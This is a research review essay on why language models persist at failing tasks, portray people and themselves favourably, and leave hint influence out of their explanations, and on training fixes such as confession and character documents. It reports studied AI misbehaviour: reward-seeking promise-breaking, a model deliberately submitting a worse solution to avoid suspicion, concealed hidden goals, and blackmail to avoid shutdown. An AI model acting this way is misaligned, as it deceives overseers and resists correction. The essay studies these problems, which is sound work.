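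The reward is therefore a more plausible explanation for agents that refuse to stop. Anthropic seems to take this explanation seriously. After several security incidents during testing last summer, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of two problems with its models' behaviour, and pointed to early research on models that seek reward. Cheng and colleagues note that most tests of agents also reward persistence, so developers have had little reason to notice the problem.

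The evidence is still indirect, because every agent in these studies had already gone through post-training. Some of it fits neither explanation well. Cheng and colleagues found that models were better at recognising impossible tasks when they reasoned first, and that dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate of going ahead with such tasks from 54.6% to 17.5%. Neither change involves new training, so some agents may carry on simply because nothing prompts them to consider whether they should.

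Comparing a base model with the later versions made from it would help to separate the causes. Base models are bad at using tools, so researchers would have to use written logs. They could write a project log in which one approach has failed five times, end it before the next step, and have each version continue it, counting how often it tries the same approach again, switches to another or gives up. They would also need logs in which the sixth attempt would succeed, so that a model that always gives up doesn't score well. The corpus is a likely cause if the base model already persists too long, while the reward is a likely cause if the problem appears only after reinforcement learning.

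The kind of document would matter, since a base model might give up more easily when writing a student's diary than a company's progress report. A finished assistant might also persist because post-training had taught it to imitate the kind of expert who never seems to give up in the corpus. A stronger experiment would therefore continue a model's pretraining on text with either many or few abandoned plans, as Gandhi and colleagues did with backtracking, and then train each version with and without a reward for honestly reporting failure. If text is the main cause, the versions trained on more abandoned plans should abandon bad plans more often, with or without the reward. If the reward is the main cause, the rewarded versions should do so regardless of the text.

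The Countdown results suggest that the two causes may be hard to separate. Reinforcement learning did little to improve Llama until it had learned to backtrack by training on text. A reward for stopping might be just as ineffective for a model that almost never stops.

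## Unflattering motives and honest self-description

A scientist who admits that an experiment failed may still not mention having chosen the topic because it was fashionable. People seldom publish such motives, and readers can rarely check them. A model trained on text that omits them might describe people in general, or itself, too favourably. Either error can occur without the other, since many people think well of themselves but not of humanity.

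### How models picture people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, used gambles to test how models picture people. They took 9,831 problems from an existing collection in which at least 15 people per problem had chosen between two gambles. The researchers defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payoff over many plays. By this standard, a 50% chance of $12 beats a certain $5 because it is worth $6 on average, although a cautious person might reasonably take the $5.

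The researchers asked five models to predict which gamble a person would choose. When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rational choice but at only 0.61 with people's real choices. The small Llama 3 model's predictions correlated at 0.57 with the rational choice, and people's real choices correlated with the rational choice at only 0.48. The results were similar when the models estimated what share of people would pick each gamble, so they were not just naming the more popular option every time.

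The effect depended on GPT-4o reasoning before it answered. When it answered at once, the correlation between its predictions and the rational choice was 0.28, lower than for people. Perhaps, when it reasoned, it worked out which gamble was better and assumed that the person would do the same. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen. So it could predict irrational choices, but it expected too few of them from people.

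Liu and colleagues suggest that edited text may be responsible, because editors remove mistakes and bad logic from articles and books before models train on them. They did not test this. People also assume that others are more rational than they really are, and a model could pick up this assumption from the way people write about each other, even if nobody hid anything. Another of their results supports this alternative. When GPT-4o inferred what someone liked from what they chose, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. People also do little to hide bad gambling, so the gambling experiment provides little evidence about greed or envy.

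#### Polite company

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models invent characters and write their conversations in a chatroom. They compared the characters' jobs with estimates of world employment and with how often job titles appear in Google's collection of digitised books:

| Type of work | World employment | Mentions in books | Models' characters |
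|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 52.2% | 26.6% to 62.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | 13.6% | Up to 13.5% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary work, such as cleaning | 40.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% to 6.4% |

Relative to their numbers, professionals get about 120 times as many mentions in the books as the workers in the bottom row. The models' characters resemble the books far more than the world. We would expect this if the models had inherited a reporting bias. However, an invented chatroom need not represent the world's workforce, and one full of farm labourers might be just as unrealistic.

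The conversations were also more cheerful than human ones and contained fewer words of disagreement. The human chats were between paid strangers, who were probably already being polite, so the gap would presumably be larger for an argument between siblings. Post-training is a strong rival explanation for these differences. Bian and colleagues examined two datasets of the kind developers use in training, in which people or models had scored answers for quality, and found that the preferred answers were more positive. The reasoning model o3 was much closer to people than the other models were, and in one of two comparisons its tone did not differ significantly from that of people. Bian and colleagues describe their evidence about causes as correlational.

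Models can also rate individuals too favorably. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT four letters from each of 155 Czech people over 15 and asked it to rate the writers' personalities. Its ratings were more positive than the writers' own questionnaire answers on all five traits. But the letters included a job application and an apology, in which people try to make a good impression, so the ratings may simply reflect how the writers presented themselves.

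*PACIFIC* (2026) describes a case that looks more like tact. A model tried to infer users' personality traits from their stated preferences. It identified every high score but only 0% to 40% of the low ones, such as a low score for openness in someone who likes routine. It did much better when it judged abstract answer choices instead of a user, so it could evidently recognise a low score but was less likely to assign one to a user. *PACIFIC* attributes this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may have taught the model to treat a low score as an insult.

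#### Speaking for someone else

The wording of a question can show whether a model lacks an accurate picture of people or has one that it doesn't use. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) compared three models' answers to questions from a 2020 American election survey with those of 5,441 real respondents. The models answered as thousands of imaginary voters and too often chose the socially desirable option, such as more government spending to help people pay for health insurance.

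The researchers then reworded the questions, partly by asking what "this respondent" would think instead of asking "you". This brought two of the three models' answers closer to those in the real survey. Switching to the third person alone reliably reduced the bias towards desirable answers in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. These models apparently contained more accurate information about voters than their answers reflected when the questions addressed them as voters. People in surveys also answer more frankly when a question is about someone else.

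On every question the researchers scored for desirability, the desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one, so some of the bias may be political. The researchers suspect the bias comes mainly from developers' efforts to suppress stereotypes, but they did not test any base models.

### Personality tests for the model itself

Nobody knows a model's true personality, so researchers can't check its answers to a questionnaire against the truth. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, got round this by asking the same questions in different ways. They used a standard test with 100 items, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. In one condition, every item came in a new conversation. In others, the model received up to 20 items together, which made it easier to recognise a personality test. GPT-4's average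 scores changed as follows:

| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 up |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 up |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 up |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 up |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 down |

All five changes are in the direction people find more attractive. Their average size, 1.20 standard deviations, would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 88th. The other models shifted too. The change between one item and ten ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4.

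Salecha and colleagues think that the models respond to signs of evaluation. After five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the questions as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as giving it five items at once, even when it saw only one item. Rewording the items made little difference, so the models were probably not repeating memorised answers. When the researchers reversed the items, so that agreement meant the opposite, the shift fell by about half, so a tendency to agree with any statement may explain some of the shift but not all of it.

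The table allows a less suspicious reading. When GPT-4 answers one item at a time, most of its average scores are close to 3, the middle of the scale. An assistant may give noncommittal answers to isolated questions about its feelings, then settle on a definite personality once the task clearly calls for one. Part of the shift would then be from no personality to some personality. This would not explain why the personality is always so pleasant.

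One remedy is to make the model choose between equally attractive statements, such as "I am punctual" and "I am generous". *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) tested this on nine models. The models' answers leaned heavily towards the desirable end on ordinary rating scales, but much less when they had to choose between such statements. Their choices still largely reflected their assigned personalities.

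#### Confidential and public answers

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) took a more direct approach in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They used the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which psychologists have long used to detect people who want to look good. It includes statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". They dropped 17 statements that made no sense for a computer program and gave 20 models the remaining 16. They promised in one version of the prompt that the answer would stay confidential, and warned in the other that they would publish it and that readers could trace it to the model.

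A score of 1 means that a model admits to undesirable behaviour in confidence and denies it in public, and a score of −1 means the reverse. GPT-4o scored 0.09, compared with 0.60 on a test of whether an irrelevant number sways an estimate. So the promise of confidentiality made little difference to GPT-4o's answers, much as anonymity alone did not get most schoolteachers to share their failures.

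But the test detects only a change between the two settings. A model scores zero if it claims perfect honesty in both, or if it admits its faults in both. The promise is also just a sentence in the prompt, and a model that has learned how companies test chatbots has little reason to treat it as true.

GPT-4o scored much higher, at 0.59, on another of Malberg's tests. The researchers told the model that it had failed or succeeded at a task, then asked how far internal factors, such as its own ability, explained the result. The score means that GPT-4o claimed much more responsibility for successes than for failures. The tasks were imaginary, so there was no correct answer, but people show the same bias when they explain outcomes. This test comes closer to measuring flattering accounts of motives and causes than a personality score does.

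#### What "I always admit my mistakes" is worth

On the Marlowe–Crowne scale, agreeing with that statement counts as a warning sign, because almost nobody can truthfully say "always". A model's agreement is even weaker evidence, because a model normally answers with no record of its other conversations, while a person can at least think back over past mistakes. The model's reply probably describes how an assistant ought to behave, or the character it has learned to play.

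A model's willingness to admit mistakes also matters little if it doesn't notice them. On average, the models in *Self-Correction Bench* failed to correct most of the errors planted in their own mathematics answers, yet any of them could still have agreed with the statement. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model admits mistakes by giving it answers that contain some.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models' questionnaire answers with profiles based on how they respond to users' requests. It includes four pairs of base and post-trained models. The models in each pair share the same pretraining, so this is one of the few studies that can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. For values, the average correlation between the questionnaire answers and the profiles was 0.32 before post-training and 0.34 after. For personality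 traits, it fell from 0.53 to 0.28. Agreement on traits got worse in two pairs and stayed the same in the other two.

Four pairs are too few for firm conclusions, but the base models' self-descriptions already matched their behaviour poorly, and post-training did not reliably fix this. The mismatch does not necessarily mean that the models were flattering themselves. A base model has no settled character, so its answers to a questionnaire may come from one imaginary author and its response to a user's request from another.

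### Reasons that models leave out

A model's explanation of its answer is easier to check if the researcher controls the reason for that answer. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is A, and the model now answers A. The hint almost certainly caused the change, so an honest explanation should mention it.

Chen and colleagues used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned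 to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models disclosed the hint about 54% of the time when it was a professor's opinion, but only about 36% of the time when it was a statement that they had given the same answer before. Model family and training method predicted disclosure better than model size did. Since these models presumably learned from broadly similar web text, a shortage of frank admissions in that text can't easily explain such large differences.

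The figures depend on the method used to classify the cases. Young found that three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints from a professor, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict.

#### Frank in the working, silent in the answer

Reasoning models write their working separately from the answer, and many products show users only the answer or a summary. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". The search covered 10,506 cases in which a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

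| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Working mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Working doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. This share also differed greatly between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers.

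This resembles a person who thinks one thing and publishes another, but the count probably exaggerates the resemblance. The working usually runs to thousands of tokens, so it is much more likely to include words like "source", "pattern" or "evaluation" for unrelated reasons. Short answers to multiple-choice questions leave out most of the reasoning, embarrassing or not. Some models would also have picked the same wrong answer without a hint, and so had nothing to disclose.

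If models were imitating human embarrassment, they should most often leave out the most embarrassing hints. There is some sign of this. When models mentioned a hint in their reasoning, they left it out of their answer in 62.7% of cases if it came from leaked or unauthorised information, but in only 38.7% if it came from a professor. But the rate was highest, at 72.2%, for hints that the model had already given the same answer, even though being consistent isn't embarrassing.

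Young also describes research by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A person who did this would seem to be taking credit for help and blaming others for mistakes. A more mundane explanation is that the model comments on harmful hints because they conflict with its own reasoning, which helpful hints don't.

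#### Shortcuts without a hint

Models leave things out even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes solutions in which a model took a plainly illogical step and continued as if it had proved something. To test whether the models could recognise these steps, the researchers showed them their own solutions in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found fault with all 13 solutions in which a person had confirmed such a step.

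That doesn't show that the model knew it was bluffing. Claude also flagged 40 solutions with no confirmed shortcut, so it objected to 53 of the 69 it read, and a reader who objects that often will catch most real faults. The model may also have recognised a bad step only on rereading, just as writers often find mistakes in old drafts that they had missed at the time.

### False confessions

More candid training text may not solve the problem. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) asks whether a model's statements could ever be evidence that it has feelings or desires. A model trained on text in which millions of people say they are thirsty can write "I want a glass of water", although it has no use for one. Human raters may also have rewarded it for claiming feelings or for denying them. In either case, the statement may have no connection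 with anything inside the model.

The same applies to motives. A model trained on memoirs might confess to vanity as readily as a model trained on press releases denies it, and neither statement need be true. What makes a confession informative is how much more likely it is when the motive was really at work:

odds after a confession = odds before × (c₁ / c₀),

where c₁ is the chance that the model confesses when the motive affected its answer, and c₀ is the chance that it confesses when the motive did not.

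Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wish to please the user shapes 20 of every 100 answers. A model reports this motive for 2% of its answers, whether or not the motive was present. Developers then train it on candid text until it reports the motive for 60% of its answers, still regardless of whether it was present. For every 100 answers, the model now makes 12 true reports and 48 false ones, so the chance that a given report is true is still 20%. If the model instead reported the motive for 60% of the answers it shaped and 6% of the others, that chance would rise to about 71%.

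The hint experiments measure c₁ but not c₀, because Chen and Young counted disclosures only where the model had followed the hint. Researchers should also count how often a model says that a hint influenced it when it would have given the same answer anyway. Otherwise, a model that always said the hint influenced it would appear perfectly honest. Similarly, researchers who train models to report their own misconduct should count how often the models report misconduct that didn't happen.

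Perez and Long propose several ways to make self-reports more reliable. Developers could train a model on many questions about itself that have checkable answers, such as how accurate it is on some topic or which part of the prompt most influenced its reply. They would then test it on kinds of questions it had not been trained on. If it did well, its answers to uncheckable questions would deserve somewhat more trust. Comparing it with a model trained on similar questions that aren't about itself would show how much its answers depended on general knowledge.

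Perez and Long also suggest removing human accounts of inner life from the corpus, so that a model would have fewer to imitate. For motives, this would mean removing both boasts and confessions, which is nearly the opposite of adding the candid text that people withhold. They acknowledge that a model might then struggle to discuss inner life at all. Another option is to trace which training documents most influenced a self-report. If a model's confession of vanity depended mostly on a few celebrated memoirs, we would learn little about the model from it.

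### A likeable character, or one that pleases the grader

Post-training could produce flattering self-descriptions even if no text were withheld. Developers want an assistant that is calm, conscientious and friendly, and they reward answers that fit. A model trained this way should score low on neuroticism, and that score might be accurate. The preference for positive answers that Bian and colleagues found would also make self-descriptions more flattering, as would the tendency of post-training, described by Marks and colleagues, to select a character close to a helpful human professional.

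A pleasant character could explain high scores, but it explains less well why GPT-4's scores rose when the model could recognise a test. The rise would make more sense if models had learned to adapt to whoever is judging them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

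The researchers could not simply describe the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a capable model might suspect a trap. Instead, they made two copies of each version and trained both on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. If f is the behaviour of interest, the measure is

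grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the leaders don't − rate of f when the leaders want f and the grader doesn't.

In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish a programming task only by using it. The results were as follows:

| Stage of reinforcement learning | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
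|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both stages share a pretraining corpus, so withheld text can't explain why the gap grew. The late version kept its promise in 91% of the cases where it believed the grader valued honesty, so anyone who saw only those cases would think it trustworthy.

As a basic check, the researchers also trained another model to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leaders, and the method correctly identified the favoured party on short programming tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the honesty result held in a second test, in which a model could avoid a penalty by falsifying reports to a regulator.

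One limitation is that these versions of o3 had not had the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. Another is that both sets of documents made promise-breaking rarer in the early version, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. The late version's 87% was also close to its rate without any documents, so the clearest effect was that documents about an honest grader made it behave well.

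Reward-seeking is a particular problem for anyone who relies on self-reports. Some models in the study recognised tests of reward-seeking and sided with the user because they expected graders to reward it. Such a model's answer would suggest loyalty to the user even though its motive was reward. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is very close to self-presentation, though the audience is a possible inspector rather than the readers of a published text.

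The corpus may still supply the methods. These require information about what graders are and what looks suspicious, and a model can learn both from ordinary writing about exams, audits and fraud. Reinforcement learning then affects how often the model uses that information.

However, the broken promises show only how the model acted. The experiment did not measure whether it gave honest reasons afterwards. Researchers could find out by combining the experiment with the hint test. They would train one copy of a model to believe that graders reward candid explanations and another to believe that graders prefer polished ones, then count how often each copy mentions a hint it used and how often it claims to have used a hint that made no difference. If the copies' disclosures matched what they believed graders preferred, the reward would be the more likely cause.

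## Adding the missing text to training

If models are overconfident or slow to admit mistakes because they were trained on too little candid text, training them on more of it should change how they behave. The change should also appear in situations unlike those in the added text, since a model that admits errors only about capital cities has learned a routine rather than a disposition. Such training can therefore test this explanation, and training on correction traces, retry data and mathematical pages rich in backtracking has already done so in part.

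If adding candid text to training corrects a model's habit, that does not prove that the lack of such text caused it. The added text might offset a habit that came from human raters or from rewards for finished work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding candid text has an 80% chance of helping if its absence caused the problem and a 60% chance if something else did. Someone who starts out 50% confident that its absence was the cause should move to 57% after a success and 33% after a failure. A failure is therefore more informative, provided that the added text resembles what people withhold.

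### Reconstructing the thinking behind finished text

A model can guess at thoughts that were never put into words. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band et al., 2025) treats a web page as the compressed result of a longer line of thought. Its example is Geoffrey Hinton's remark that GPT-4 is "humanity's butterfly". To understand the remark, a reader has to know something about caterpillars and about how GPT-4 learned from human writing, neither of which Hinton explained.

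If X is the published text and Z is the thinking behind it, the model learns

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z),

which means that it first produces the thinking and then the text that follows from it. The Z here plays the same part as the unwritten z's in Xiang and colleagues' account of a mathematical proof. The procedure is as follows:

1. A program splits each page into passages of about eight sentences.
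2. GPT-4o-mini reads a passage along with the three before it, and writes down the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to the passage.
3. The program puts these thoughts between special markers, before the passage in about half of cases and after it in the rest. From the first order the model learns to think before it writes, and from the second it learns to infer the thoughts behind a text.

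Ruan and colleagues continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on mathematical web pages. Every version trained on about 8 billion tokens in total, and all but one started from the same 480 million tokens of web pages:

| Training text | Competition problems solved | School word problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
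| Paraphrases of the pages | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Reconstructed thoughts helped more than a much larger supply of ordinary pages, as we would expect if finished text lacks something a learner needs. But GPT-4o-mini, which generated the thoughts, knows far more mathematics than TinyLlama and may have passed some of it on. The paraphrases with reasoning steps, which also came from GPT-4o-mini, gave about 70% of the improvement on competition problems without separating the thinking from the text.

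To depend less on the stronger model, the researchers also had TinyLlama write its own thoughts. It began with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts for 240 million tokens of text. It then drafted four candidate thoughts for each new passage, and a program picked one at random, with chances proportional to

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X),

where q is the probability with which the model drafted that thought after seeing the passage. This favours thoughts that are plausible in themselves and that make the passage easier to predict. The researchers trained a new model on the results and repeated the cycle. Scores on competition problems rose for three rounds and then levelled off. Scores on school word problems fell from round to round, though they stayed above those of models trained on plain pages. The researchers suspect that so much mathematics had harmed the model's grasp of everyday language.

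The experiments measured the model's skill at mathematics, but not whether it became less confident or quicker to drop a bad approach. The reconstructed thoughts also seem to restore the missing steps of an argument but few of the failed attempts that mathematicians leave out. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to supply missing knowledge and derivations, and it wrote them in a clean, orderly form. For the windmill problem, such a thought might explain why it helps to start with a line that splits the points in half. It would not describe an hour wasted on the convex hull, because the finished solution contains no trace of that hour. TinyLlama learned to write thoughts from these examples, so it was unlikely to add dead ends in later rounds.

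### Practice at admitting mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained a model directly on admissions of error. They wrote short conversations around 385 factual questions at high-school level. Each question appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the admissions in these 770 conversations, so it learned to make mistakes and then admit them.

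They tested the result on something very different. The model worked through tasks of 20 to 150 turns while following a secret goal. In one task, it played a tutor that had to get the user's email address. In another, it planned a trip but could book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. The system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, set the secret goal and told the model not to reveal it. Afterwards the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden goal. They scored the replies with

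F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of admissions that were true and recall is the share of hidden goals that the model admitted to. The original GPT-4.1 denied everything and scored 0. After training, the model scored 0.98. It falsely confessed in no more than 1% of the runs without a hidden goal. The experiments with hints in multiple-choice questions lacked a check of this kind, and it shows that the model had not just learned to confess to everything.

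When questioned further, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks.

The training conversations involved no secrets and no long tasks, so the change generalized well beyond them. But a shortage of admissions in earlier training does not explain the change well, because GPT-4.1 already admitted simple factual errors almost every time someone asked. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions and included the wrong answers only as context, it revealed no details of its hidden goal in any task. This version of the training most resembles reading other people's confessions, and it had the least effect.

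Another experiment suggests that the model had learned to report what it took to be true, and that this carried over, rather than a habit of saying "I was wrong". The researchers chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, so it apparently believed that answer. When they trained one copy to say, correctly, that these answers were false, most of the benefit disappeared. When they trained another copy to say that the answers were true, which matched its apparent belief, much of the benefit returned. A corpus of human confessions contains many examples of "I was wrong", but they reflect what the writers believed, not what the model believes.

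Some of the confessions may also have been disobedience, because the system prompt told the model to keep secrets. After training, the model followed its system prompt over a conflicting request from the user 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. The model also pursued its hidden goals as successfully as before, so candour can be a style that a model adopts when questioned, with little effect on what it does next. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes something similar in everyday use, where models act abashed when someone calls them out and then do the same thing again.

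#### The price of invented mistakes

Chaurasia, Tan and Li found a more serious problem in a 2026 follow-up. They trained a copy of GPT-4.1 with the original recipe and asked it factual questions that GPT-4.1 could answer. The copy got 43% wrong, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1. The training had taught it to give false answers on purpose, and it did the same on new questions. Such a model might be useful for questioning another model about its work, but it would make a poor assistant.

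They therefore replaced the invented mistakes with ones that GPT-4.1 makes naturally. This brought the error rate down to 11%, but most of the wider benefit disappeared. In one test, the system prompt told the model to argue for a given answer and hide any mistake. The score was

admissions when the answer was wrong − admissions when the answer was right,

both as percentages. The model that had trained on invented mistakes scored 48 points. The one that had trained on natural mistakes scored 5, about the same as the original GPT-4.1.

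Chaurasia and colleagues looked for the reason without much success. Results were almost the same for mistakes the model strongly believed and mistakes it rarely made, which is evidence against the idea that a model can't learn to confess mistakes it believes in. All of these experiments used GPT-4.1, mostly with a single training run for each version.

This pattern is the reverse of the one in sudoku, where practice on planted errors did little to help with natural ones. The tasks differ, though, because a model has to find an error before fixing it, whereas GPT-4.1 presumably knew that the invented answers were false. The important result for the claim is that sincere admissions of real mistakes, the closest match to what people leave out of their writing, carried over poorly here.

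### Rewarding a separate honest report

Confession training changes the reward rather than the training text. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model answer a request and then write a separate report on whether it had done what was asked. Another model scored the report for accuracy, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer.

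Suppose a cheating answer fools its grader and earns one point. An honest report about the cheating earns another point, and a false report earns nothing. The model then scores highest by cheating and confessing, for a total of two points. The method therefore removes the incentive to hide cheating but leaves the incentive to cheat in place.

The researchers mixed this training into ordinary reinforcement learning, then tested the model in unfamiliar situations where it sometimes misbehaved, for instance by answering questions wrongly on purpose. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the extra training and improved somewhat with it. The researchers found no deliberate omissions in the incomplete confessions, before or after training. The trained model's remaining failures came from confusion or ambiguous cases. So the training may have made its confessions more thorough without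 making them more honest. On some tests, the model also became slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing honesty. A weak grader checked whether each line of an answer had the right number of words. During training, the model learned to trick the grader into accepting wrong counts, but it also came to admit nearly all of them in its reports. The researchers did not repeat the run without rewarding confessions, so it's unclear how much the reward contributed.

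It may not matter much whether the report is separate. When Wang and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on honest self-reports, average honesty in five unfamiliar settings rose from 27% to 52%. In three of those settings, researchers had first trained the models to lie. Reserving part of the reply for honest statements, and training the model to treat that part differently, worked no better than training the assistant to be honest in general.

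If a new reward is enough to make a model report its faults, the model must already have learned from the corpus what a frank report looks like. So where confession training works, it supports the view that rewards affect how often a model is candid, not the view that the corpus has left models unable to be candid.

### Documents that show a character

Developers can also add text about the character they want the model to have. These documents mostly describe AI systems, not people's hidden doubts, but training on them can still show whether added text produces a disposition that lasts through post-training.

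In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the models' rate of bad behaviour in tests from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. So, at least for this kind of text, changing the corpus alone can change how the finished assistant behaves.

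OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from adding documents of this kind in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI made OpenAI's model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents. These effects tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic chats and agent tasks, whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour made no substantial difference.

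#### Reasons as well as actions

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models. They tested Claude in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, which reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

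Examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked even better. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should think and act. Without this revision, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

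The researchers also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Training on both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were about blackmail. Many of the stories narrated the character's private thoughts, including how it made decisions and dealt with self-criticism. Ordinary documents seldom contain such thoughts, so this part of the experiment comes closest to supplying what people leave out. But Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the inner monologue was necessary, and they say any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

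They attribute much of the original problem to the corpus. Claude's safety training had included few tasks with tools, so they think it fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a different name, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the problem came from text that people published, such as science fiction about dangerous machines, rather than from text that people withheld.

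The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. This may be because Anthropic's training tasks aimed to prevent harm and so pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reasoning training probably didn't do this. A harder test would be to train a model on the documents and then reward the opposite trait, such as finishing a task by any means. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating.

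They also found that the model's answers about what Claude believes differed from its answers about what it believes itself, so it had learned about the character without fully adopting it. Good behaviour can also stay confined to familiar situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in them. In very different situations, it behaved badly far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Training a model to refuse to blackmail an engineer may therefore do little to make it point out its own mistake in a spreadsheet.

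### Training on self-doubt

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used text that sounds much more like private thought. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts to events. They chose six such beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, they trained copies of ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Only the reactions differed between beliefs, not the events.

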